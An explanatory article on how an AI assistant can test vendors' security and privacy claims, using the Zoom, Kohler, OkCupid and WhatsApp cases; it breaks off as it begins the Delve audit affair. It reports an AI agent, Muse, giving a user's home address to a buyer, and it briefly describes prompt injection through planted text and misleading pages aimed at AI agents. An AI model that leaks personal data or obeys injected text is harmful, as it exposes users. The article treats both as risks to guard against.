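# How an AI assistant can check a service's security and privacy claims before sharing user data

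## What the assistant has to judge, and what counts as evidence

AI assistants are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as answering email, booking travel or selling second-hand goods. Much of this work goes through outside services, which need personal data to do their part. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) lists payment details and email credentials among the things an assistant needs for ordinary tasks.

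Meta launched an assistant of this kind, Muse, in September 2026, and OpenAI has since released a line of them called dots. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard. Muse arranged a pickup with a buyer and gave out Robb's home address, and the buyer turned up late at night without Robb knowing anything about it. Meta said this happened because Robb had earlier granted an "always allow" permission. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the reporter that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but that there is "no taking back" data it has already seen. The same is true of any outside service that receives a copy, so the assistant has to judge a service before sending it data.

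Robb's trouble was about permission, which engineers have tools to handle. The system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* intercepts each request to an outside service, checks it against the user's rules on which data may go to which party, and asks the user when the rules don't cover the case. But rules like these depend on some opinion of the party, which often comes from what the service states about itself.

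Suppose a user asks an assistant to have 40 pages of medical letters translated by a service that describes itself as "end-to-end encrypted, SOC 2 certified, run in secure enclaves, never stored". Each part of that description is a security claim, a statement about who can read, keep or alter the data the service receives. The operator, whoever runs the service's servers, wrote the description and earns money if people believe it. Something is evidence for a claim to the extent that it appears more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The description is therefore weak evidence, because a dishonest operator can publish the same words as easily as an honest one, although a false statement may later lead to regulatory action or a lawsuit.

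Refusing to share data by default doesn't solve the problem, because a service can't translate letters without receiving them. *PromptPET* (2026) points out that AI agents in general perform better the more their users reveal, so users have to disclose some data to get anything done, but they can't see whether a provider follows its stated practices.

### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody can run the function backwards to recover the file, or in practice find a second file with the same hash. So if two people each hash their copy of a program and get the same string, they have the same program.

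Public-key cryptography uses a pair of linked keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key will decrypt it. To sign a document digitally, the owner hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the document. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, an explainer from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes signing as encrypting the hash with the private key. That description fits only some signature schemes, but the logic is the same in all of them. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed that exact document, but not that the document's contents are true.

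The assistant still needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular name, and a certificate authority is an organisation that checks the name and signs the statement. Often another authority vouches for that one, and so on up to a "root" key that the user's device already trusts. This series is called a certificate chain. CISA compares certificates to driving licences. Like a licence, a certificate identifies its holder but gives very little evidence of how the holder will treat user data.

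Encryption comes in several kinds, and for each it helps to ask where the data is and who holds the key. Encryption in transit, usually with TLS (the protocol behind "https" addresses), protects data while it moves across a network. The protection ends where the connection ends, which is normally on the operator's own equipment. Encryption at rest protects stored data, for instance against someone who steals the disk. It generally does not keep out the company that stores the data, because cloud providers typically manage the keys themselves, as the UK data regulator, the ICO, explains in *Encryption scenarios*, part of its guidance for organisations.

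End-to-end encryption is much stronger. The sender's device encrypts the message, the recipient's device decrypts it, and the company in the middle passes along text it has no key to read. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that the company must not be able to learn even whether a message contains a given word. The paper also describes the limits of this guarantee. It does not cover metadata, such as who writes to whom and when, and it fails if the app has a bug or malware infects the device. It also does not prevent a device at either end from sending a readable copy somewhere else.

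A translation service, though, has to work on the text, which it can't do while the text is encrypted in the ordinary way. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that is meant to keep a program and its data hidden from the machine's owner while the data is in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry paper, defines a TEE by three properties: outsiders can't view the data inside, alter the data, or alter the code. Outsiders here include the operating system and the company's own administrators. Companies usually market a TEE as an "enclave", which ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, defines as an environment of processor and memory alone, isolated from every other process on the same machine. A TEE can also produce a remote attestation, which is a hardware-signed report of the hash (called a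 measurement) of the software inside it. A distant party can check this report.

None of these tools protects against every attacker, and two services that both advertise enclaves may protect against quite different ones. A threat model states which attackers a protection is meant to stop and what they are assumed able to do. *Threat model*, written for ordinary users by the digital-rights group EFF, reduces this to identifying who is likely to want the data, why, and what means they have. The Confidential Computing Consortium's fuller model covers malicious software on the host machine, and also someone who plugs a device into a port or pulls data out of the memory chips. It excludes attackers with long access to the hardware and an electron microscope, and attackers who tamper with the processor at the factory. Apple assumes a more capable attacker for Private Cloud Compute, the servers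 that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the model includes an attacker who has physical access to a server and the skill to defeat some of its hardware protections, so Apple also tries to make it impossible to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.

### Four questions inside one claim

The assistant has to judge whether the design, if it worked exactly as described, would keep the data from the people the user is worried about. A reassuring statement can leave this unanswered, as it did with Microsoft's Recall, which takes a snapshot of a PC's screen every few seconds so that the user can search them later. At the launch in May 2024, Microsoft promised that the snapshots "stay locally on your PC". Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) recounts that a security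 analyst, Kevin Beaumont, then found a database of everything the user had seen, including messages since deleted from the apps they came from. Even if the snapshots never left the PC, malware or anyone else who used the machine could get at them. Microsoft later added encryption and made the feature opt-in.

The assistant also has to judge whether the service actually runs that design. A company can publish an excellent design and run something else, either through fraud or because its system hasn't kept up with its documents. Apple acknowledges that even when a cloud AI service relies entirely on open-source software, which anyone may inspect, there is no widely deployed way for a user's device to confirm that the service is running that software unmodified. When Apple announced its system, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) asked how outside experts could verify that the data centre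 was running the software they had audited.

The assistant has to judge whether the operator behaves as promised. Many promises are about people and business arrangements, and these can be broken even when the core program works correctly. Apple gives two innocent examples. Engineers investigating a fault might log thousands of user requests at the point where TLS ends, and an administrator backing up a server during an outage might copy sensitive data along with everything else. Other cases are more deliberate. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined the websites and apps of nine well-known conversational AI services. They found that several passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside advertising and tracking companies, often with identifiers that point to the individual user. The sample is small and covers chatbots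 rather than translation services, but it is still a poor record for the kind of company an assistant will often deal with.

The assistant also has to judge whether a claim that is true now will stay true. Instagram offered end-to-end encrypted messages, at least to some users. In March 2026, *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (Wicho, 2026) reported that the option would end on 8 May, and that it had been off by default and unavailable in many places. By July, *Meta discontinues AI image generation feature within three days of launch* (IANS, 2026) noted that Meta had switched it off. An assistant that recorded in April that Instagram offers end-to-end encryption would have been wrong by mid-May, even though nobody had lied to it. A service can also change while keeping its name. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some requests will now run on Google's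 servers with NVIDIA chips, under the same five requirements as before. It also says the new part will be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over a summer preview, so the protections in place depended on the week the assistant checked.

Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different questions. Besides remote attestation, the main kinds are audit reports, reproducible builds, transparency logs, and the assistant's own tests. In an audit report, an outside firm states what it examined and what it found. A reproducible build lets anyone compile the same source code into the same program, bit for bit. A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which changed or deleted entries can be detected.

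| Evidence | Question it bears on most | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The service's technical documents | Is the design sound? | Whether anyone built it that way |
| Audit report | Does the operator behave as promised? | Systems outside the audit, and everything since |
| Remote attestation | Is that design what runs? | Whether the program is any good, and what happens to data outside the TEE |
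| Reproducible build | Is that design what runs? | Whether a server is running the program at all, and whether anyone competent has read the source |
| Transparency log | Will this still hold next month? | Whether anyone examines the new versions |
| The assistant's own tests | Does the operator behave as promised? | Whatever happens inside the servers |

The third question is the hardest to answer. Remote attestation can put some of the service's conduct beyond the operator's control, if the attested program gives staff no means of access. For the rest, an assistant has only an audit of past conduct and what can be observed from outside the service.

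### The medical letters, claim by claim

"End-to-end encrypted" is a claim about design, and an odd one for a translation service to make. If only the user's device held a key, the service couldn't read the letters to translate them. Apple says that "complete end-to-end encryption is not an option" for its own AI servers for this reason. Instead, it encrypts data from the user's device to a particular server whose software the device has checked. The translation service may mean something similar, with an enclave at the other end, or it may equally mean TLS. The assistant needs to find out who holds the key at the other end.

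SOC 2 is a US accounting-profession standard for reports on a company's security controls, so "SOC 2 certified" is a claim about the company's past conduct. Its value as evidence depends on which systems the auditors examined and when, and a badge on a website doesn't show either.

Of the four claims, "run in secure enclaves" is the one that hardware can help confirm. The assistant would want to know how much of the service runs in them. If the letters are scans, a program has to turn the images into text before translation, and that program might run on an ordinary server.

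A claim that data is "never stored" is about both what the service does now and what it will do in the future. Apple observes that when a cloud AI service promises not to log certain data, researchers generally have no way to verify the promise, and the service itself often has no way to enforce it durably. "Stored" is also ambiguous, since it may or may not include error logs, backups, or a subcontractor's copy.

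The claims also depend on one another. If remote attestation confirms the enclave, and the program inside it has no code for writing the letters to disk or sending them elsewhere, then "never stored" starts to look checkable. "End-to-end encrypted" also has a defensible meaning, though Knodel and colleagues would object to the term because they argue that TEEs and end-to-end encryption fail under different conditions, so one can't simply replace the other. If the enclave claim fails, the assistant is left mostly with the operator's word and an audit report it hasn't yet seen.

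### How an assistant's position differs from a person's

Someone with letters to translate will look at the website, perhaps notice the badge, and upload the file. An assistant can read the whole privacy policy and the audit report, verify a signature, and look up a hash in a public log, and it can do this for every transaction. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that would use this advantage to settle routine consent requests according to the user's privacy preferences, pass uncertain cases back to the user with an explanation, and sometimes advise against using a service at all. Extra reading only helps if it covers new sources, because ten pages by the same operator count as one source.

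Mistakes also spread differently. A person who trusts the wrong translator exposes one set of letters. If a model tends to accept "SOC 2 certified" as settling the matter, it will tend to do so for every user who wants a translation, and the errors won't cancel out, because every copy of the model has the same habit. A dishonest operator can exploit this by opening an account with the same assistant, trying a hundred wordings of the privacy page and publishing the one that works best. (The same uniformity has a good side, since a developer who corrects the habit corrects it for everyone.)

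Language models are open to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material a model reads so that the model will follow the outsider's instructions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) warns that malicious tools or files can use it to reach a user's sensitive data, and Privacy International describes a hypothetical Spotify playlist whose name takes over an assistant. An assistant judging a security claim is more exposed than most, because it has to read what the service has written, including the comments in its code. Even without a hidden command, a marketing page headed "security summary for AI agents" can mislead an assistant by listing checks that nobody performed. Signatures and hashes are useful here partly because a separate program can check them and get the same result whatever the surrounding page says.

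## How vendors overstate security, and how to turn a slogan into a claim that can be checked

Before an assistant can look for evidence that a claim is true, it has to know what would make the claim false. Marketing language often leaves this open. "Protected by end-to-end encryption" is true of almost any website if one of the "ends" can be the company's own server. If it can't, the same words make a very strong promise that few services keep. So the assistant has to rewrite the phrase before testing it, and a usable rewrite answers five questions:

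1. Which data does the claim cover? Message text, attachments, recordings, backups and metadata often get different treatment.
2. Whom does the protection keep out? It might be eavesdroppers on the network, or it might also be the company's staff and subcontractors.
3. At which stage does it apply: while the data travels, while it sits in storage, or while a program works on it?
4. Does every user get it by default, or only those who find a setting or pay for a plan?
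5. Who holds the keys?

The answers fit into one sentence: "Nobody except ___ can read ___ while it is ___, for users who ___, because only ___ holds the key." The assistant fills the blanks from the vendor's technical documents and privacy policy, which are usually more precise than the home page. If an answer is missing, the assistant assumes the one least favourable to the vendor until the vendor replies in writing. This is slightly unfair to honest companies with carelessly written documents, but they can correct the assumption with one email.

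Then the assistant writes down something that would show that the sentence is false. For the translation service with the medical letters, the rewrite might be "Nobody except the user and the program in the enclave can read the letters, from upload to deletion, for any customer, because only that program holds the key." That sentence is false if an ordinary server turns the scans into text first.

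### Zoom and the location of the keys

Zoom's security claims are well documented because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, investigated the video-meeting company. Zoom advertised "end-to-end AES 256-bit encryption" for all meetings. AES is a standard cipher, and 256 bits is the length of the key. According to FTC guidance for businesses, Zoom made this claim on its site, in its app and in its security guides, and told healthcare providers that the encryption made the platform suitable for remote appointments.

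The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* alleges that Zoom had falsely claimed since at least June 2016 to protect meetings with end-to-end, 256-bit encryption. According to the FTC, Zoom's own servers kept keys that could have given the company access to what people said in meetings, and the encryption key was 128 bits long. Commsrisk's *Zoom 'Undermined' Security of Users; Settles with FTC* reports that no meetings had end-to-end encryption except those on Connector, a product that customers host themselves.

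The false claim about key length mattered much less than the false claim of "end-to-end" encryption. A computer that tried a trillion 128-bit keys every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, but a company that already has the key can decrypt the data without guessing. An assistant that checked only the strength of the cipher would have missed the more serious false claim.

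The FTC also objected to Zoom's claim that recordings went into secure cloud storage "once the meeting has ended", because Zoom first kept them unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. In July 2018, Zoom described a Mac update as minor bug fixes when it also installed a hidden web server, which reached 3.8 million computers. The server bypassed a Safari prompt that asks users before a link opens an app, and it stayed behind when people deleted Zoom. Release notes are security claims too, and an assistant shouldn't trust them more than the marketing page.

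Zoom's encryption claim lasted almost four years. MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Zoom Settlement, Despite Acting Chair's Dissent* traces the first public challenge to a report in The Intercept in spring 2020, when the pandemic had made Zoom widely known. The FTC announced its complaint and a settlement that November, and the commissioners approved the final order 3–2 in January 2021 (FTC, 2021). By then Zoom had begun to offer real end-to-end encryption.

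### Kohler and the missing second end

In October 2025, the bathroom fittings maker Kohler launched the Dekoda, a $600 camera that hangs on the rim of a toilet and analyses its pictures for signs about the owner's health. Kohler promised that "end-to-end encryption" protected the data. 404 Media's *Kohler's Smart Toilet Camera Not Actually End-to-End Encrypted* reports that the technologist Simon Fondrie-Teitler found that the company would have access to the pictures and might train AI on them.

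The wording should have raised a question. Messages have a sender and a recipient, but nobody uses a Dekoda to send pictures to a friend, so it was unclear who was at the other end. Fondrie-Teitler asked Kohler, which said that it was the other end. The data is encrypted on its way to the company's systems, which then decrypt and process it. This is ordinary HTTPS, plus encryption of the stored copies.

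With the blanks filled in, the claim becomes "Nobody except the user and Kohler can read the pictures while they travel to Kohler." This is true, but marketing departments are unlikely to use it.

It took an exchange of emails to establish this, and an assistant could do the same before the user pays, if the company answers. Several news outlets had repeated the claim in their coverage of the launch, so an assistant that counted those articles as confirmation would have been counting Kohler's press material several times. Kohler may not have meant to deceive anybody, since a confused vendor can make the same false claim as a dishonest one, and 404 Media's reading is that the company didn't know what the term means.

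### Zero access, no logs, military-grade, anonymised

"Zero access" can mean that the company can't read the data it stores. Some password managers and backup services achieve this by encrypting files on the user's device with a key that never leaves it. But the phrase can also mean that company rules forbid employees to look. Kohler told Fondrie-Teitler that a mixture of encryption, technical safeguards and "governance controls" kept identifiable images from its employees, and a company can change its governance controls. A checkable claim has to specify which meaning applies, as in "No employee and no program of the company can decrypt the stored file, because the key exists only on the user's devices." That claim is false if a user who has lost every device and every key can still have the company restore the files by confirming an email address, because the company must have had a key.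 Even if the claim is true, it covers only storage, so a translation service that advertises "zero access" still has to explain what happens during translation.

For "no logs", the first and third questions matter most. According to WhatsApp's information page for police, which the Texas attorney general quotes in State of Texas' *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026), WhatsApp does not store delivered messages, or transaction logs of them, "in the ordinary course of providing our service", and it deletes undelivered messages after 30 days. It may also preserve user information when it believes in good faith that this is needed for safety, for legal process or to enforce its terms. A company could shorten this careful wording to "no logs" without quite lying. For the medical letters, a better statement would be: "The service deletes the text and the translation within an hour of delivery,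 including copies in error logs, in backups and at subcontractors, unless a court orders otherwise." This makes several specific claims that could be proved false. The assistant usually can't check them from outside, but it knows what an auditor or an attested program would have to confirm. A vendor's refusal to give a number of hours is also useful information.

"Military-grade" usually refers to AES with a 256-bit key, which the FTC describes as strong enough for "TOP SECRET" messages. The phrase describes only a cipher, so it answers none of the five questions. It doesn't specify which data is protected or who is kept out, and a company can encrypt everything with AES-256 and still store the keys next to the data. The assistant should remove the phrase and see whether any claim remains, because often none does.

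When a vendor says data is "anonymised", the assistant should also ask what someone could work out by combining it with other sources. Suppose the translation service removes the patient's name from the letters but leaves the hospital, the date of an operation and a rare diagnosis. A colleague who remembers that week would recognise the patient. A claim that can be checked would be "Nobody who receives the processed letters could tell whose they are, even with access to public records and what acquaintances know." The timing of the removal also matters. Kohler said it trains its algorithms only on de-identified data, but it receives the identifiable pictures first and strips them afterwards, so de-identification doesn't protect users from Kohler itself. Some data can't be anonymised by removing names, since a photograph of a face still shows the face.

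### OkCupid broke a promise that was clear enough

Rewriting helps with vague claims, but it does very little against a company that makes a clear promise and breaks it, as the FTC says the dating service OkCupid did.

OkCupid's privacy policy limited sharing to certain kinds of recipient, such as service providers and business partners, according to Global Dating Insights' *FTC Settles with Match Group Over OkCupid User Data Sharing* (2026). In 2014 OkCupid gave user data to Clarifai, an AI company that belonged to none of the permitted groups. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, which settles the case, describes the recipient as a facial recognition company. National Law Review's *FTC Enforcement Alert* (2026) reports that OkCupid shared nearly three million photos, along with location and demographic data, and that no contract restricted what Clarifai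 could do with them. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The FTC also alleges that OkCupid and its affiliate Match took extensive steps from 2014 onwards to conceal the sharing.

An assistant reading that policy in 2014 could have filled in most of the blanks and would still have been wrong. It might have noticed that "business partners" is vague and asked for a list of the companies that receive data, along with their contracts. A dishonest operator would have left Clarifai off the list, and the assistant could not have detected the omission, because outsiders can't see data moving from one company's server to another's.

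### The WhatsApp lawsuits

WhatsApp tells its three billion users that "not even WhatsApp" can read their personal messages. This claim is well-formed because it covers the content of personal messages and calls, rules out access by WhatsApp and its owner Meta, applies by default, and places the keys on users' devices. WhatsApp also discloses exceptions. When one user reports another, WhatsApp receives up to five of the reported person's recent messages. The promise also doesn't cover metadata or some chats with businesses.

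Several lawsuits dispute the claim. In January 2026 users from Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa brought *Dawson v. Meta Platforms* in federal court in San Francisco, relying on unnamed whistleblowers. According to Courthouse News' *WhatsApp dodges lawsuit over message privacy*, they allege that a Meta employee sends an engineer a "task" asking for access, usually gets it with little or no scrutiny, and can then call up any user's messages by ID number. A second suit, *Shirazi v. Meta Platforms*, makes similar claims for US users and adds that contractors from the consulting firm Accenture, who reviewed flagged content, had broad access to messages. Texas sued separately in May. Its petition cites press reports that a US Commerce Department agent had investigated and concluded that Meta stores WhatsApp messages and can view them unencrypted. The department had already abruptly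 ended that inquiry, according to La República's *Meta desestimó la demanda por las acusaciones de privacidad de WhatsApp* (2026).

Meta denies all the allegations. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that WhatsApp cannot access people's encrypted communications, according to Dunya News' *Texas sues Meta, WhatsApp over encryption privacy claims*. WhatsApp called the class action "a complete work of fiction".

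No court has yet decided who is right. Judge Rita Lin dismissed *Dawson* on 23 July because the plaintiffs hadn't explained how the whistleblowers knew what they claimed, but she allowed them to try again. She also refused Meta's request to punish the plaintiffs' lawyers for bringing a baseless case. According to National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026), she reasoned that someone could obtain messages without breaking the encryption, by taking them from the phone before encryption or after decryption. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 4 August with new allegations attributed to a former Meta contractor, and Meta again asked for dismissal. Levine's *WhatsApp Encryption Lawsuits Against Meta* (2026) reports that, as of 26 September, both sides had filed all their arguments and the judge planned to decide without a hearing. The US users' case had gone to private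 arbitration in July because WhatsApp's terms of service require it.

An assistant shouldn't take the July dismissal as a finding that WhatsApp is secure, because a complaint with no detail about its witnesses would probably fail at this stage even if they were telling the truth.

Better evidence could come from the app itself. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who discloses about two weeks of consulting for Facebook in 2016, points out in Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* that the encryption happens on the user's phone. If Meta can read nearly everyone's messages, the app must be sending Meta either the messages or the keys, and the code to do so must be on billions of phones. WhatsApp doesn't publish its source code, but anyone can download old versions of the compiled app and take them apart. Green admits that this is a big job for specialists,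 though researchers have done it for various parts of the app. This test also covers the judge's point about taking messages from the phone, since a copy made before encryption still has to leave the phone somehow.

Green considers one way WhatsApp could cheat without leaving a trace in the code. Its servers distribute users' public keys, so they could send false keys and intercept messages. But users can detect this by comparing security codes, and it would be very hard to do this to everybody for ten years without anyone noticing.

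Evidence from inside Meta would help too. If the "tasks" exist, there should be records of them, and a named former employee could describe the tool under oath. Knowing whether the messages on the screen came from users' reports would be particularly useful. A moderator who saw a stream of private messages might conclude that all messages were available, when the tool showed only reported messages, which WhatsApp says it receives. This is speculation, but it would explain how the whistleblowers could be sincere even if the encryption works.

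Texas says WhatsApp doesn't show its source code even to outside security auditors, while Green says the company claims to share the code with reviewers but publishes no routine reviews. A published review would do more for WhatsApp's credibility than another denial. For now, the broad allegation (nearly all users, every message, since 2016) looks unlikely, mainly because so many people have had the chance to find evidence of it. Green thinks it's reasonable to trust WhatsApp on this point and recommends Signal, whose code is public, to anyone who doesn't.

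Cloud backups are a more immediate concern for most users. A phone may include WhatsApp's message database in its backup to Apple or Google. On an iPhone, that backup is end-to-end encrypted only if the user has turned on Advanced Data Protection.

### Five ways to overstate

These cases, along with Instagram's optional encryption discussed earlier, show five common kinds of overstatement. Some claims belong in more than one row, such as Kohler's, which excluded the wrong party and covered the wrong stage.

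| Overstatement | Where it occurred | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong party excluded | Kohler kept out eavesdroppers but could read the pictures itself | Can the company read it? |
| Wrong stage covered | Zoom left recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days before secure storage | When and where is the data readable, and for how long? |
| Wrong scope | Zoom claimed end-to-end encryption for all meetings, but only Connector meetings had it | Which data, products and customers does the claim leave out? |
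| Wrong default | Instagram offered encrypted messages but left the option off | Does a new user get this without changing a setting? |
| Unfalsifiable wording | "Military-grade", or WhatsApp's "your privacy is our priority" | What would anyone observe if this were false? |

OkCupid isn't in the table because the company's conduct contradicted its policy. The WhatsApp allegations, if true, would belong in the same category. The assistant can't expose this kind of lie by asking about wording, so it needs some reason to think the vendor wouldn't risk lying.

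### What the threat of a lawsuit is worth

Part of that reason is legal. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices in the US, and states have their own versions, such as the Texas statute behind the WhatsApp suit. A company that publishes a false security claim therefore risks legal action, so a company's published claim is somewhat better evidence than an anonymous assurance.

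Specific claims are easier to enforce than vague ones. A regulator can prove that Zoom's servers held the encryption keys, but it would have a hard time proving that privacy was not a company's priority, and courts generally treat vague boasts as salesmanship. So when a vendor agrees to put the rewritten sentence in writing, the assistant gets a clearer claim, and the vendor faces more legal risk if it is false.

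In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and other matters. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), a jury found 43,899,720 violations, each with a penalty of up to $5,000. The maximum total was about $219 billion, which the judge reduced. The risk of such a large penalty gives companies a strong reason not to mislead users, but it doesn't stop all of them, since the same laws were in force when Meta misled those users.

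Enforcement is also slow. Shanklin's *Meta ordered to cough up $25 billion in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) traces that case to Cambridge Analytica, a nearly decade-old scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. The FTC acted on OkCupid's data sharing about twelve years after it happened, and the settlement carried no fine. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the order does not require the companies to notify users or run a compliance programme. Zoom's penalties were lighter than the headlines suggested. The FTC order imposed 20 years of outside security assessments, but two of the five commissioners dissented. One objected that the order gave affected users no recourse, and the other that it meant "more paperwork" in place of accountability (Orrick, 2021). A separate class action, which covered other complaints besides encryption, cost Zoom $85 million. Law Street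 Media's *$85M Settlement Receives Final Approval Over Objections in 'Zoombombing' Class Action* puts the class at about 150 million people, which works out to less than 60 cents each.

Deterrence depends on the penalty a vendor would actually pay, multiplied by the chance that it has to pay. In an invented example, a small company owns $200,000 and can win $300,000 of extra business with a false claim. If it has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught and ruined, the lie costs it $10,000 on average, because it can't lose more than it owns. For Meta, the same chance of a $25 billion judgment would cost $1.25 billion on average. By the time the small company is caught, its owners may have closed it and opened another. If it is abroad and has no property in the user's country, a regulator may win its case and collect nothing.

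The chance of being caught also depends on where the evidence would be. Green trusts WhatsApp partly because getting caught would be ruinous, but that reasoning holds only because the incriminating code would be on every user's phone. OkCupid's data, by contrast, went from one company to another out of public view. Liability is therefore a better reason to trust claims that outsiders could check anyway than promises about what happens on the vendor's servers, where the assistant needs the most help.

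The assistant can look up some of this in a minute or two, including where the company is registered, how long it has existed, and whether it is already under an order like Zoom's, which makes a new false statement riskier for the company. The terms of service may cap the company's liability or send disputes to arbitration, as WhatsApp's did for its US users. A company's location can also help a user. Judge Lin held that the foreign plaintiffs in *Dawson* could use US and California law because Meta's servers and systems are there. If a two-year-old translation company is registered overseas and its terms cap liability at $100, the threat of a lawsuit gives the assistant almost no extra reason to believe the claim "never stored".

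## What audit reports and certificates show

Auditors can do things an assistant can't, such as interview engineers, read the list of people with database access, and check whether a deletion job ran. The threat of a lawsuit does least to deter a company from breaking promises about what happens on its own servers, and an audit report may be the only outside evidence of whether it keeps them. But the company pays for the audit and decides much of what the auditor examines.

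### How a SOC 2 examination works

The AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, writes the SOC 2 standard, and only a licensed accounting firm (a CPA firm) may sign a SOC 2 report. The auditor doesn't issue a certificate, so "SOC 2 certified" is a marketing term. Some vendors say "SOC 2 compliant" instead, but Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that the term "compliance" is never used in SOC 2 examinations.

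The company chooses which system the auditor examines. A translation company with a website, a phone app and a connection for business customers could submit only the business connection and still put the badge on its website. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An assistant sending medical letters would want the report to include confidentiality and privacy, because those deal with how long the company keeps data and how it disposes of it.

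Then the company picks its controls, which are the rules and mechanisms it uses to meet the AICPA's general criteria. For instance, the criteria require a company to restrict access to data, so one control might be "each quarter, a manager reviews the list of staff with database access". The auditor judges whether the controls meet the criteria, designs a test for each control, and records the result. Asking an employee whether the reviews happen is the weakest test, and inspecting the dated records of four reviews is better. The Journal of Accountancy article warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on asking employees.

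Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose the service is set to delete letters after an hour, but deletion fails for one letter in twenty. An auditor who checks 25 letters at random has a 28% chance of finding nothing wrong.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, so it would still be accurate if the company switched them off a few days later. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated over a period, typically between three months and a year. This makes it much better evidence for a promise like "never stored", which has to hold every day.

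The report opens with the auditor's opinion. An "unqualified" opinion is favorable and means the auditor found the controls suitable and, in a Type II report, effective. A "qualified" opinion means the same except for some stated problem. An "adverse" opinion is a failing result, and auditors who couldn't get enough evidence may decline to give any opinion. Management's signed statement and its description of the system come after the opinion, followed by a long table of controls, tests and results.

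The assistant should focus on that table. It lists exceptions, which are cases where a test found that a control hadn't worked. An auditor can list several and still give an unqualified opinion. One late access review shouldn't cause much concern, but a failed deletion job would matter a great deal for the medical letters, whatever the auditor's opinion.

Audit reports often don't cover subcontractors. Under the carve-out method, the company names a supplier, but the auditor doesn't examine that supplier's controls. If the translation service sends scanned letters to another firm that turns them into text, the translation service's report could show no problems and cover nothing that happens at the other firm, so the assistant needs that firm's report too. Most reports also list things that customers must do themselves, such as removing old user accounts, and the auditor's conclusions assume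 that customers do them.

Even a flawless Type II report does not show that an operator is unable to read data. A control such as "only authorised employees can open customer documents" implies that some employees can. An auditor who confirms it has confirmed that the company keeps a list of authorised employees and follows it, whether the list has 3 names or 300. Kohler, for example, could have had excellent controls over its staff and still have held the decryption keys for the pictures from its toilet camera.

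### Certificates, penetration tests and code audits

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. An outside certification body checks that the company identifies its risks, assigns someone to deal with them and reviews the results. A company that passes receives a certificate, which normally lasts three years with smaller audits in between. The certificate states its scope, and a separate document lists the controls the company has chosen to apply. Customers usually see only the certificate, which contains no tests or results, so the assistant can learn much more from a Type II report, which includes a table of tests.

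In a penetration test, the company hires people to attack its systems for an agreed number of days and report the weaknesses they find. If they find none, that is mildly reassuring about outside attackers, though it only shows that these testers failed to get in during that time. It is irrelevant to the operator's own access. The quality of these tests varies enormously, and some companies run an automated scanner for an afternoon and call the output a penetration test.

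A code audit is more relevant to the user's concerns than a SOC 2 report because the auditors read the program itself. They can check whether a phone encrypts messages before sending them and where it keeps the keys, which SOC 2 reports don't cover. Threema, a Swiss company that makes an encrypted messaging app, has published several such audits. An audit covers only the versions that the auditors received, and apps change every few weeks, so an assistant should compare the version numbers in the report with the one on the user's phone.

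Code auditors also miss things. The Berlin firm Cure53 audited Threema's apps in 2020 and gave a broadly favourable verdict. *Three Lessons From Threema* (2023), by Paterson, Scarlata and Truong of ETH Zurich, then described seven attacks on the protocol, the rules by which the apps and servers exchange messages. Threema replied that it had since replaced the protocol and that the attacks had little practical importance. Even so, a serious flaw had remained for more than two years after the favourable audit. Checking an app's code is different work from checking its cryptographic design, and an audit lasting a few weeks may not cover both.

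For the medical letters, the four kinds of document would help with different claims:

| Document | What the outsiders examine | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | The company's chosen controls, over a period | "SOC 2 certified", and part of "never stored" if they tested deletion |
| ISO 27001 certificate | How the company manages security | None of the four claims directly |
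| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers get in within the agreed time | None directly, though a break-in could disprove one |
| Code audit | One version of the program | "End-to-end encrypted" and "never stored", if the service runs that version |

None of these reports or certificates confirms the company's claim that its servers "run in secure enclaves". An auditor could see enclaves in the company's cloud account on a given day, but the assistant would be relying on that visit as evidence of what the servers do with its user's letters months later.

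### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In 2026 an anonymous investigator alleged that, for hundreds of companies, nobody had.

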